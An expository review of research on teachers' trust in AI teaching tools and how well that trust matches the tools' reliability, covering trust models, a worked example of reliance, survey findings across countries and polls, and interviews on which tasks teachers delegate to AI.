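# Teachers' trust in AI teaching tools and how far it matches the tools' reliability

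## What it means to trust an AI tool to the right degree

AI teaching tools are programs that use artificial intelligence to do or support part of a teacher's work. For example, a program might give a pupil's essay 14 out of 20, and the teacher can accept that score or change it. Accepting it saves several minutes, but if it is wrong, the pupil gets the wrong mark and the teacher is responsible. Changing it may correct the program's mistake or introduce the teacher's own. Researchers who study teachers' trust in AI examine how teachers make this choice and how often they make it well.

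Marking tools score essays, short answers or worked problems. Feedback tools write comments on a pupil's draft, often without a score. Teachers also use general chatbots, or products built on them, to draft lesson plans, quizzes and worksheets. Tutoring systems set exercises for pupils, respond to their answers and report progress to the teacher, while early-warning systems use records such as grades and attendance to predict who will struggle. Many papers call all of these tools AI-EdTech. Their mistakes take different forms, such as an unfair mark, a false statement on a worksheet or a warning about a pupil who is doing fine. It also matters whether the teacher sees the output before the pupils do. Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, argued that teachers should be able to review, change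 and if necessary override a tool's recommendations before these go to students. How much this helps depends on how well teachers judge when to step in.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control them. In *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues applied this to schools, defining teachers' trust in a tool as the extent to which they willingly accept the vulnerability of bringing it into their everyday teaching. If the tool fails, a teacher might give a pupil an unfair grade, lose a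 parent's goodwill or spend an evening repairing a bad lesson plan.

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that people perceive in the other party. Ability is competence at the task, integrity is holding to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence is wishing that person well. A teacher might believe that a marking tool can recognise a sound argument, that it applies the same criteria to every pupil, and that the company behind it set out to help schools. Because ability is specific to a domain, Mayer and colleagues held that the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "trust them to do what?" A teacher who has seen a tool write good quiz questions still needs separate grounds for trusting it to mark essays.

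Benevolence is the quality that fits software least well. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather, they wrote, but does not trust it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar objection from some philosophers, who hold that real trust requires good will or a response to moral commitments. A program has neither, so in their view people can rely on AI but cannot strictly trust it. Everett and colleagues answer that people still treat AI as something they can trust, and cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See gave an earlier answer in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that drew mostly on aviation, driving and industrial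 control. They granted that automation has no intentions, but said that it embodies those of its designers and that users can ask what the designers meant it to do. This answer seems more useful for teachers, because it directs the question about good intentions to the people who built and sold the tool.

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is the act of using or accepting its output, whatever one feels about it. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, the effort of setting the machine up and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person acts on trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive, so a teacher whose opinion of a tool never changes could accept its scores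 for homework but refuse them for a final exam. Mayer and colleagues also pointed out that people cooperate without trust when they have no alternative or when outside controls protect them. A teacher whose school requires the tool may be in that position. A teacher who rereads every essay before accepting the score is also in that position, in a way, because Mayer and colleagues counted monitoring as a sign that someone is declining to take the risk.

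People's stated trust in AI can differ from how they act. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgments about equally after hearing from either. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but went to AI more often because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. The sample was small, the students were not teachers, and the researchers relied on the students' accounts of their own habits. The finding still gives a reason why a questionnaire about trust may predict little about use.

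### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and leads to misuse. Their review describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the machine's capability and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

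The relevant capability of a teaching tool is its reliability, meaning how often it does a given task correctly across the students and work it is used with. Consistency is not enough, because a program may give an essay the same wrong score every time.

Trust can match a tool's reliability on average and still be too high or too low in particular cases, so Lee and See described two further properties of well-placed trust. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A teacher who feels "fairly confident" in both a tool that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If a marking tool does well on factual answers and badly on irony, a teacher with a single level of trust for the whole product will trust it too little on factual answers and too much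 on irony, even if that level exactly matches the tool's average reliability.

Specificity in time matters because software changes. Robustness is how well a tool's accuracy holds up when the wording, the students, the subject or the version of the underlying model changes. If a tool is not robust, a teacher's experience with last year's class is weak evidence of how it will perform with this year's, and trust that matched the tool's reliability in June may no longer match it in September, even though the teacher has done nothing differently.

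### How a teacher comes to trust a tool

Lee and See sorted the information that trust in a machine is based on into three kinds: performance (what the machine does, including its record so far), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). They matched these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the three grounds for trusting a person in Mayer and colleagues' model. Trust in a person often starts from observed conduct and only later grows into faith, but trust in a machine can develop in the reverse order, because a new user has read a description of its purpose and has not yet seen it perform. A teacher in the first week with a new tool may have little to judge it by except the supplier's account.

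A later review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also titled *Trust in automation*, asked why trust varies so much between people and occasions. It covered 127 studies from 101 papers, all of them experiments in which people worked with an automated system towards some goal, and it divided trust into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it.
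- Situational trust depends on the setting and on the user's state at the time, including self-confidence. A teacher may trust a marking tool more at the end of a long day, or less when marking outside their own subject.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. It has an initial part, which a person forms before using the system, and a dynamic part that changes during use, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains.

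A person's disposition to trust matters most before they have used a system. *Do you still trust me?*, a 2020 experiment by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues with 49 undergraduates, measured how trust then changes with experience. Each student lent money over several rounds to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who promised to repay the loan with a share of the earnings. The partner kept the promise for three rounds, and the students' trust ratings rose by 0.27 points a round. Then the partner paid back less than promised, and ratings fell by 1.06 points, more than the total gain from the earlier rounds. This agrees with a pattern Lee and See had reported from industrial simulations, in which a machine's worst behaviour affects trust most. Predictability also matters. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. A teacher can easily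 correct for a tool that always marks two points low, but has no rule for correcting one that is usually exact and occasionally far off.

Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. People who distrust a machine don't use it, so they never see it improve, while people who trust it check it less and miss its faults. How far a teacher can escape this loop depends on the tool's design. Lee and See noted that people can observe some automation even when nobody relies on it. For example, a teacher can mark an essay first and then compare that mark with the tool's suggested score. When a tutoring system answers pupils directly, the teacher can't make such a comparison without going through its records.

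In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) applied Hoff and Bashir's model to teaching tools, with 41 chemistry teachers. They studied explanations, meaning information shown with an output to say why the tool gave it, such as written reasons or highlighted passages. Teachers who understood the recommendations better also trusted and accepted them more. Greater acceptance is an improvement only where the recommendations are right. An explanation helps calibration if it raises trust in correct outputs and lowers trust in wrong ones, which a study cannot determine by measuring trust alone.

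### Errors in both directions

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the same definitions and treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Each error concerns a single decision, so a teacher can over-rely on a tool for one essay and under-rely on it for the next.

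One tendency behind these errors is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when contrary evidence is available. In marking, that evidence is the essay itself, which is on the same screen as the score. Divided attention makes the problem worse. Lee and See reported that people who only had to watch a machine caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks, and whose machine was highly reliable, missed many. The result held when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. These findings don't show that teachers behave like pilots, but a teacher with thirty essays to mark and a class to prepare has to divide their attention in much the same way.

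Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the machine does better than people. One cause is that users who start out assuming a machine never errs may abandon it at its first mistake. Another is that people overrate themselves. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation copied the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

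### Four teachers and one hundred scripts

A hypothetical example shows the difference between how much teachers rely on an AI tool and how well they rely on it. The tool scores 100 exam essays and gets 80 right. Because essays have no answer key, a score counts as right if it matches the one a panel of experienced markers would settle on. Four teachers use the tool, and each would get 70 of the 100 right without it.

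Teacher A accepts all 100 of the tool's scores and finishes with 80 right. Teacher B ignores the tool and finishes with 70 right. Teacher C accepts 76 of the tool's 80 right scores and wrongly changes the other 4. C also corrects 12 of the 20 wrong scores and accepts the other 8, finishing with 88 right. Teacher D accepts 84 scores, the same number as C, but picks them at random and re-marks the other 16 with the usual 70% accuracy. On average, about 67 of the scores D accepts and 11 of those D re-marks are right, for a total of about 78.

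| Teacher | Scores accepted | Right scores accepted (of 80) | Wrong scores accepted (of 20) | Right at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 84 | 76 | 8 | 88 |
| D | 84 | about 67 | about 17 | about 78 |

C and D each accept 84% of the tool's scores, but C ends ten scripts ahead because C accepts 95% of the right scores and 40% of the wrong ones, while D accepts 84% of both. C's trust has what Lee and See call specificity, which D's lacks. If asked, the two might still report equal trust in the tool, and that trust would look calibrated for both, since their 84% acceptance rate is close to the tool's 80% accuracy.

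A does better than B, and slightly better than D. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, argues that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the relative accuracy of person and machine, and that total reliance can give better results when the machine is much more accurate. A teacher who cannot tell the tool's good scores from its bad ones gains nothing by occasionally overruling it. If the tool got only 60 scripts right, B's refusal would get ten more right than A's acceptance. Which policy is better depends on the tool's reliability, so a teacher who does not know how reliable it is has no way to choose between them.

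### What a study has to measure

The simplest measures of reliance count how often people reach the same decision as the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines one of them, the agreement fraction, as the number of final decisions that match the system's divided by the total number of decisions. This fraction includes agreement that the system did not cause. If B's mistakes are independent of the tool's, B will match the tool on at least 56 scripts without looking at any of its scores.

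Asking people for their own answer first removes that problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this initial answer. The switch fraction is how often people drop it for the tool's answer. Weight of advice, which suits answers on a scale, is how far people move towards the tool's answer. For example, a teacher who first gives 10, sees the tool's 14 and settles on 13 has moved three quarters of the way. Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was good.

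For that, a study has to sort the cases by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter. Where the teacher's first score is wrong and the tool's is right, the teacher can switch to it or wrongly hold out. Where the teacher's is right and the tool's is wrong, the teacher can hold firm or give way. Each pair yields a proportion:

- relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ (correct switches + wrong refusals to switch)
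- relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ (correct refusals + wrong switches)

Suppose again that the teachers' mistakes are independent of the tool's. Then both are right on 56 scripts, both are wrong on 6, only the tool is right on 24, and only the teacher is right on 14. C switches to the tool's answer on 20 of the 24 (0.83) and holds firm on 12 of the 14 (0.86). D's rates are 0.84 and 0.16. The two teachers switch almost equally often when only the tool is right, so the gap between them comes from the scripts on which only the teacher was right. A teacher who chose correctly at every disagreement would get 94 scripts right.

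This method may lead teachers to judge essays more independently than usual, because they must commit to a mark before they see the tool's score. In ordinary marking, the score is already on the screen when they start to read. Researchers who want to keep the normal order of work can still count the right and wrong outputs that each teacher accepts, as in the table above. They also need enough wrong outputs to count, and a tool that is right 95% of the time will make only about one mistake in twenty essays. Experimenters therefore often add mistakes of their own, called planted errors, to see whether people catch them.

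To show that teachers' trust in an AI tool is calibrated, a study must record, for each case, whether the tool was right and how the teacher responded. A survey scale of how much teachers trust the tool and a test of how often it is right don't provide that case-by-case record.

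## Surveys of what raises and lowers teachers' trust

A survey can reach hundreds of teachers and show which beliefs and circumstances go with trust, but it cannot show whether a teacher accepted an AI tool's wrong score. Researchers usually ask teachers how far they agree with a set of statements about AI in teaching and average the answers into a single score, whose meaning depends on the statements used.

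### The Nazaretsky questionnaire

Tanya Nazaretsky and colleagues wrote one such questionnaire in Hebrew, and later studies have borrowed it. *Instrument Validation for Measuring Teachers' Practice and Trust in AI-Based Educational Technology* (Gatongi, Greene, Barua and colleagues, 2026) describes its development. The developers gathered qualitative data on what trust in these tools involves, revised their draft after expert review and a pilot, and then gave 25 statements to 132 high-school science teachers. Using exploratory factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, they identified eight themes. One was the benefits teachers saw in AI, and three were reservations: its lack of human qualities, its lack of transparency, and anxiety about using it. The other four were teachers' confidence that they could use AI, the changes it would require in their teaching,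 what would make them trust it more, and how its advice compared with a person's.

Viberg and colleagues took 25 statements from this questionnaire and averaged them into three scores. Each score runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

- Perceived benefits: seven statements, one of which is that AI can help a teacher manage a class, for instance by spotting pupils who are off task.
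- Perceived concerns: nine statements, one of which is that algorithms miss the social, emotional and motivational side of teaching.
- Trust: nine statements, one of which is "I fully trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom."

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of an AI lesson-planning tool for low-resource schools, uses a similar set of trust statements. The first is the one just quoted without the word "fully". In others, the teacher says that they will use AI when it is available, that AI will require major changes to their teaching, or that they trust its recommendations as much as a fellow teacher's or an expert's. In three more, the teacher says that they would trust AI tools more if the tools became common, if they understood how a tool makes decisions, or if the tool had more data. A teacher could agree with all three and still distrust every tool now on sale. If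 the nine statements that Viberg and colleagues averaged are much like these, a high score partly reflects an intention to use AI and a willingness to trust it more under the right conditions.

Gatongi and colleagues tested the questionnaire on teachers who attended a two-day AI workshop at a university in the eastern United States in July 2025, and presented the results to the American Society for Engineering Education in 2026. They combined it with a 27-statement scale of teachers' knowledge about using AI and gave both to 121 middle- and high-school teachers before and after the workshop. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, which starts from a proposed grouping of the statements and checks how well people's answers fit it. On its own, the three-part grouping of the trust statements met only two of their five criteria for a good fit. One measure of misfit was 0.192, more than twice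 their limit of 0.08. They call this "slightly higher than ideal", which seems an understatement. The analysis also rests mainly on the 88 complete responses from after the workshop, a small sample for a 52-statement questionnaire, and these teachers had chosen to spend two days learning about AI.

Gatongi and colleagues got a good fit by cutting the combined questionnaire to 31 statements. They dropped every statement about reasons for not trusting AI. Teachers' answers to those statements correlated only weakly with four scores for how much they said they knew about AI (0.05 to 0.16), so the researchers concluded that the statements measured something separate. That seems a better argument for reporting distrust as its own score than for leaving it out. Teachers also differed widely in their reasons for distrust, while their answers about benefits clustered near the top of the scale. Teachers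 who see many benefits but have serious doubts may be common, and the short version would give them the same score as teachers who see the same benefits and have no doubts. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025), a mixed-methods study in US higher education, found that trust was more than the absence of distrust and that it depended on familiarity with technology, fit with one's teaching and ethical considerations.

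### Trust in six countries

Viberg and colleagues gave the full set of statements, in translation, to 508 teachers in six countries between November 2022 and June 2023. Most answered after the release of ChatGPT, when few schools had firm habits or rules for using it. The researchers recruited teachers differently in each country.

| Sample | Teachers | How the researchers reached them | Trust | Benefits | Concerns |
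|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 99 | Professional development groups and master's students in science education | 3.71 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| Brazil | 41 | Social media, school email lists and the networks of research centres | 3.69 | 4.02 | 2.91 |
| Japan | 87 | Networks of science, maths and computing teachers | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Sweden | 111 | Professional development groups, principals and a national agency's newsletter | 3.21 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
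| Norway | 102 | Principals of five upper secondary schools | 2.98 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| United States | 68 | The superintendent of one district in upstate New York | 2.93 | 3.43 | 3.66 |
| All | 508 | | 3.29 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Teachers' average rating of benefits was above the neutral point of 3 in every sample, and their average rating of concerns was below 3 only in Brazil. Average trust was close to neutral in Norway and the United States and clearly positive in Israel and Brazil. The Israeli and US averages differed by 0.78 points, which is more than the standard deviation of trust among all 508 teachers (0.68), a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average.

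Viberg and colleagues used multiple regression to find out which factors were associated with trust. This method estimates how much trust differs between teachers who differ on one factor but are alike on all the others in the model. The first model included only benefits and concerns, the second only teachers' characteristics and countries, and the third all of these.

| | Benefits and concerns only | Characteristics and countries only | Everything |
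|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | 0.45 | | 0.39 |
| Perceived concerns | −0.36 | | −0.35 |
| Self-efficacy | | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Understanding of AI | | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Variance in trust explained | 49% | 30% | 58% |

The figure of 0.45 means that, for two teachers with the same concerns, the model predicts 0.45 points more trust for the one who scores a point higher on benefits. For two teachers with the same view of the benefits, it predicts 0.36 points less trust for the one who scores a point higher on concerns. The first model has a constant of 2.82, so a teacher with 4 for benefits and 3 for concerns has a predicted trust of 2.82 + 1.80 − 1.08 = 3.54. With 3 for benefits and 4 for concerns, the prediction is 2.73.

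The two scores explain 49% of the variance, which means that using them to predict each teacher's trust makes the squared errors 49% smaller, on average, than using the overall average alone. The typical error falls from 0.68 points on the scale to about 0.49. This is a strong result for a survey of attitudes, but predictions for any one teacher are still quite uncertain.

Teachers with more self-efficacy, meaning confidence about AI in education, reported more trust, as did teachers with a more realistic picture of AI. Both links shrank and were no longer statistically significant once the model included perceived benefits and concerns. Confident teachers probably trust AI more because they see more good in it and worry less about it. The coefficients are consistent with this, since a teacher one point higher on self-efficacy scored 0.18 higher on benefits and 0.13 lower on concerns. Multiplying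 these by the weights of benefits and concerns in the full model gives about 0.12, most of the original 0.16 coefficient for self-efficacy.

Age, gender, level of education, subject taught and years of experience with classroom technology did not predict trust. The result for age is fairly firm, because the estimate was precise and close to zero. Teachers with doctorates had an estimated 0.15 points less trust than teachers with a bachelor's degree, but they made up only 7% of the sample, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real difference. Teachers who had taught for longer had fewer concerns, but they did not perceive more benefits or report more trust.

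Some cultural values, which Viberg and colleagues measured for each teacher rather than using national averages, did predict trust. Teachers with a stronger long-term orientation trusted AI more, apparently because they saw more benefits in it. Teachers who scored high on uncertainty avoidance, a preference for clear and predictable situations, also trusted it more, even when compared with teachers who had the same view of its benefits and concerns. Viberg and colleagues suggest that teachers adopt AI more readily when they feel less uncertain about it. That explains why clear guidance might help, but not really why people who dislike uncertainty would trust a new and rather unpredictable technology more. Perhaps they like a program that always gives a definite answer. If so, their trust would deserve some suspicion, since a definite answer can be wrong. Two other values, collectivism and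 what the psychologist Geert Hofstede called masculinity, predicted trust only in the full model, and Viberg and colleagues consider those results less robust.

Teachers' country mattered more than most of these traits. With other characteristics equal, the US sample's trust was 0.65 points below the Brazilian sample's. Trust was 0.16 points higher for each additional point of self-efficacy, so the gap between the two countries was about as large as the gap between teachers at the bottom and top of the self-efficacy scale. Norwegian teachers rated their own knowledge and confidence highest of the six samples but reported almost the lowest trust, while Israeli teachers rated theirs low and reported the highest trust.

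### How far these results can be taken

The samples were convenience samples, as Viberg and colleagues say, and none represents its country. The US figures describe one school district. The samples also differed in ways unrelated to nationality. Men made up 84% of the Japanese teachers and 31% of the Israeli ones, and the researchers looked mainly for science, maths and computing teachers in only some of the countries. Regression can adjust for gender and subject, which the researchers recorded, but not for the difference between teachers who answer a social media post about AI and those who answer a request from the principal. The ranking of countries is therefore weak evidence about national attitudes. The links between benefits, concerns and trust are probably more reliable, because they do not require each sample to be typical.

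Each teacher answered once, so the survey does not establish which attitude came first. Seeing benefits may lead teachers to trust AI, or teachers who already like AI may agree with favourable statements about it and disagree with unfavourable ones. All three scores came from the same questionnaire and used the same five-point scale, which tends to strengthen the links between them. The trust and self-efficacy statements may also overlap. One of the trust statements in *Shiksha Copilot* is that the teacher can use AI successfully in class, which is close to a definition of self-efficacy. If the trust score in the six-country survey included a similar statement, some of its link with self-efficacy came from that overlap.

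The measures of knowledge were limited. Two questions measured self-efficacy by asking how knowledgeable teachers felt about AI in education and how confident they were discussing it with others. A single question measured understanding of AI by asking teachers to pick the closest of five descriptions, with more than one choice allowed. They gained a point for "an algorithm for making decisions based on big data", for example, and lost one for "autonomous robots". A teacher could get full marks without knowing that chatbots invent facts or that a marking program may misjudge an unusual essay. Teachers who felt well informed about AI were also only slightly more likely to describe it accurately (a correlation of 0.13).

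Teachers' trust is hard to compare with reliability here, mainly because the trust statements did not refer to any particular tool, let alone one whose accuracy the researchers knew. Suppose two teachers both choose 4 for the statement about fully trusting AI in the classroom. One is thinking of a program that marks multiplication exercises almost perfectly, and the other of an essay scorer that is wrong a third of the time. Their trust scores are equal, but only the first teacher's trust is well placed. For the same reason, we cannot tell whether an average of 3.29 is too high or too low, or whether the Norwegian teachers were too cautious or the Israeli ones too trusting. The finding that trust rises with understanding is limited in the same way. Better understanding might correct some teachers' unfounded doubts and increase others' overconfidence, and either change would raise average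 trust.

A survey could come closer to measuring calibration by naming a tool and a task. For example, researchers could ask teachers how many of 100 essays from their own class a certain program would score correctly, then compare their answers with the actual number. This would still measure teachers' beliefs rather than their behaviour.

In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) cite the six-country study for the claim that teachers with higher self-efficacy and understanding "reported more calibrated trust, perceiving both more benefits and more concerns". But Viberg and colleagues found that these teachers had fewer concerns, with coefficients of −0.13 for self-efficacy and −0.07 for understanding, and they did not measure calibration. The misreading may have come from Viberg and colleagues' comment that a realistic picture of AI can influence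 trust by "calibrating their perceived benefits and concerns", which is an interpretation, not a result.

The error changes what the study seems to show. Teachers who saw both more to gain and more to worry about would look discerning, but seeing more to gain and less to worry about only makes them more favourable, which may or may not be justified. Haritz and colleagues use the citation to argue that depth of understanding is the main driver of calibrated trust, but other research they describe is more useful for that argument. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, people given a short introduction to machine learning relied on models that performed well and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed. A study of medical AI by Yao and colleagues found that people with more general digital literacy trusted it more, while those with more AI literacy trusted it less. So the positive link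 between understanding and trust among teachers in 2023 does not always hold, and a well-informed teacher may have good reason to trust a tool less.

### Surveys of particular groups of teachers

Viberg and colleagues also review earlier surveys, most of them smaller and confined to one country. Among 83 science teachers in Abu Dhabi, acceptance of AI was associated with perceived benefits, ease of use and self-efficacy. A survey of 140 Estonian teachers found that they knew little about AI or how it could support them. Estonian teachers in the same research saw gains for learning and productivity, but worried about AI's reliability and its effect on contact between people in the classroom. These surveys used different questionnaires, but their results are consistent with the six-country study, so the links are less likely to depend on one set of questionnaire items.

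An earlier, larger survey asked 792 teachers in the United Arab Emirates about an adaptive learning platform, a program that adjusts exercises to each pupil. Trust was associated with actual use of the platform, but so were workload, ease of use, support from the school community and a feeling of ownership over the platform. Because the teachers were answering about a system they had in their schools, their answers are better evidence about adoption than answers about AI in general. The finding also suggests that a school could raise use by reducing teachers' workload or giving them more support, without changing how well the platform works.

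In their review, Viberg and colleagues cite a survey of 187 maths teachers in Malaysia as evidence that a school's culture and resources affect teachers' willingness to use AI. School support may well matter for AI, but this survey is indirect evidence, because it dates from 2015 and its title refers to information and communication technology in general.

For trainee teachers, the concern is too much trust. Haritz and colleagues describe a risk that AI literacy may lead to over-reliance, citing a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that related trainee mathematics teachers' AI literacy to their trust in AI and dependency on it. Dependency is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it is not the same as over-reliance, because a trainee can depend heavily on a tool that is nearly always right.

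Surveys have focused less on what lowers teachers' trust once they are using a tool. Gatongi and colleagues cite earlier research by Nazaretsky's group, in which teachers expected AI output to agree fully with their own beliefs and opinions. They infer that disagreement is likely to reduce trust, much as a visible mistake does. Some loss of trust after a mistake is reasonable, but a disagreement justifies it only if the teacher was right. Teachers who always assume they were right will lose trust in a tool when it could have corrected them and keep trusting it when it shares their errors.

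People often cite these surveys to argue for training, since teachers' knowledge and confidence are easier to change than their nationality or cultural values. After a training programme run by Nazaretsky and colleagues, teachers were more willing to use AI in class. Willingness again measures how much teachers trust AI, not how well that trust matches the tools' reliability, and a supplier could also raise it with a good sales presentation.

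### What national polls add

National polls in the United States reach more teachers than the academic surveys and choose them more carefully, but they mostly measure use rather than trust. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 59% of school educators had used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year. Of those, 64% said AI gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. According to *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026), Gallup questioned 1,952 educators for this poll between 28 July and 14 August 2026, and among the users 13% reported a lot more time, 51% somewhat more, 29% no effect and 7% a loss of time.

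Growth in teachers' use of AI seems to have paused. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports figures from the research centre of the newspaper *Education Week* on the share of teachers who use AI "a little", "some" or "a lot". The share was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Langreo's later article, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026), reports that the centre found in November 2026 that use had held steady over the past year.

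Other polls give much higher numbers. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers had used AI as early as 2024–25. *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past*, from the educational publisher HMH, gives 80% for 2026, based on 1,200 educators. Some of the difference between polls must come from whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use. A teacher who once had a chatbot reword an email could reasonably answer yes to one question and no to another. HMH sells teaching materials, so its figures call for some caution, but one of them does little to promote AI. Its index of how educators rate their own knowledge, skill and comfort with AI stayed at 66.0 while use rose by 13 points in a year.

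Teachers who use AI often have serious reservations about it. In a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers, many used AI to save time and improve their materials, but a majority worried that it was making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves (Michigan Public, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, 2026). Education Week (2026) surveyed 651 teachers nationally in February and March and found that 13% were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching and another 24% were only slightly eager. Neither result measures trust in the tools' accuracy, since a teacher can object to a chatbot because it writes excellent essays.

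Most teachers also have little official help in deciding when to rely on AI. Langreo (2026) reported in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* that 82% had received no formal guidance on applying AI to their work. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 2,069 public-school teachers about ten tasks and found that fewer than one in ten had formal guidance on any one of them. For one-on-one instruction or tutoring, 69% had no guidance, formal or informal. Many teachers must therefore be judging the tools by their own experience or by what colleagues and suppliers tell them.

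None of these figures on use measures how much teachers trust AI. The Gallup poll counts teachers as users whether they check every question in a quiz drafted by a chatbot or hand it out unread. Those who don't check probably save more time, so reports of time saved are not evidence that the output was good. Teachers who don't use AI may distrust it, lack access to it, or have no task that it suits. Age differences also hint that use and trust have different causes. Gallup found that 67% of educators in their forties had used AI, against 46% of those aged 60 and over, whereas age made no difference to trust in the six-country study. The two surveys were three years apart and covered different populations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

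More direct evidence comes from Michigan, where the online-learning organisation Michigan Virtual has asked educators about both their use of AI and their trust in it for three years. *AI in Education* (2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI in their classrooms more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. Teachers' average trust in AI systems, rated from 0 to 100, rose from 43.7 in 2024 to 53.6 in 2025, then fell back to 43.7 in 2026 while use kept growing. District administrators, who are further from the classroom, averaged higher, at 54.1.

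The survey had only 136 respondents in 2026, about 64 of them teachers, and all had chosen to answer an invitation from their professional associations. Different people may have answered each year, which could explain some of the rise and fall. Michigan Virtual suggests that educators with more experience of AI may have become more familiar with its limits and the need to check its output, but adds that the data do not establish why trust fell. If that explanation is right, part of the ten-point fall brought trust closer to the tools' actual reliability. If teachers instead reacted to news stories, or to pupils cheating with chatbots, their trust in a marking tool may have fallen for reasons unrelated to how well it marks.

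## Interviews and classroom studies of what teachers hand over to AI

Teachers often accept AI's help with one task and refuse it for another, which an average trust score doesn't show. For example, one government-school teacher in Punjab, Pakistan, lets a chatbot write near-final test papers but marks every quiz himself. Another takes only ideas from AI when writing a quiz but accepts near-final marking from it. The two might well give the same answer if a questionnaire asked how much they trust AI.

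In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed both of them, along with 11 other teachers, four administrators and one student, between March and October 2026. The teachers used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and some private schools also provided lesson-planning software. One of the researchers classified how much help each teacher would accept with each of twelve tasks. The table shows the number of teachers in each category for seven of those tasks.

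| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | Draft to edit or review | Near-final help | Unclear | What teachers checked the output against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Textbook |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Rubric or answer key |
| Feedback on pupils' work | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | Rubric and their own reading of the work |
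| Report-card comments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Knowledge of the pupil's progress |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Their own goals for the class |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The pupil's circumstances |

The teachers described what they did or would do, but the researchers did not watch them work. Only one person did the classifying, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

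Nine teachers accepted AI drafts of lesson plans, but none accepted a draft of the learning objectives, which state what pupils should learn. Farooq and colleagues point out that teachers judge a plan's activities and questions by whether they serve its objectives, so a teacher who handed over both would have nothing to judge the plan by. This explanation is plausible, but the interviewers had asked about using AI to format objectives, so the teachers may have answered only about formatting. Some might have accepted a draft if offered one.

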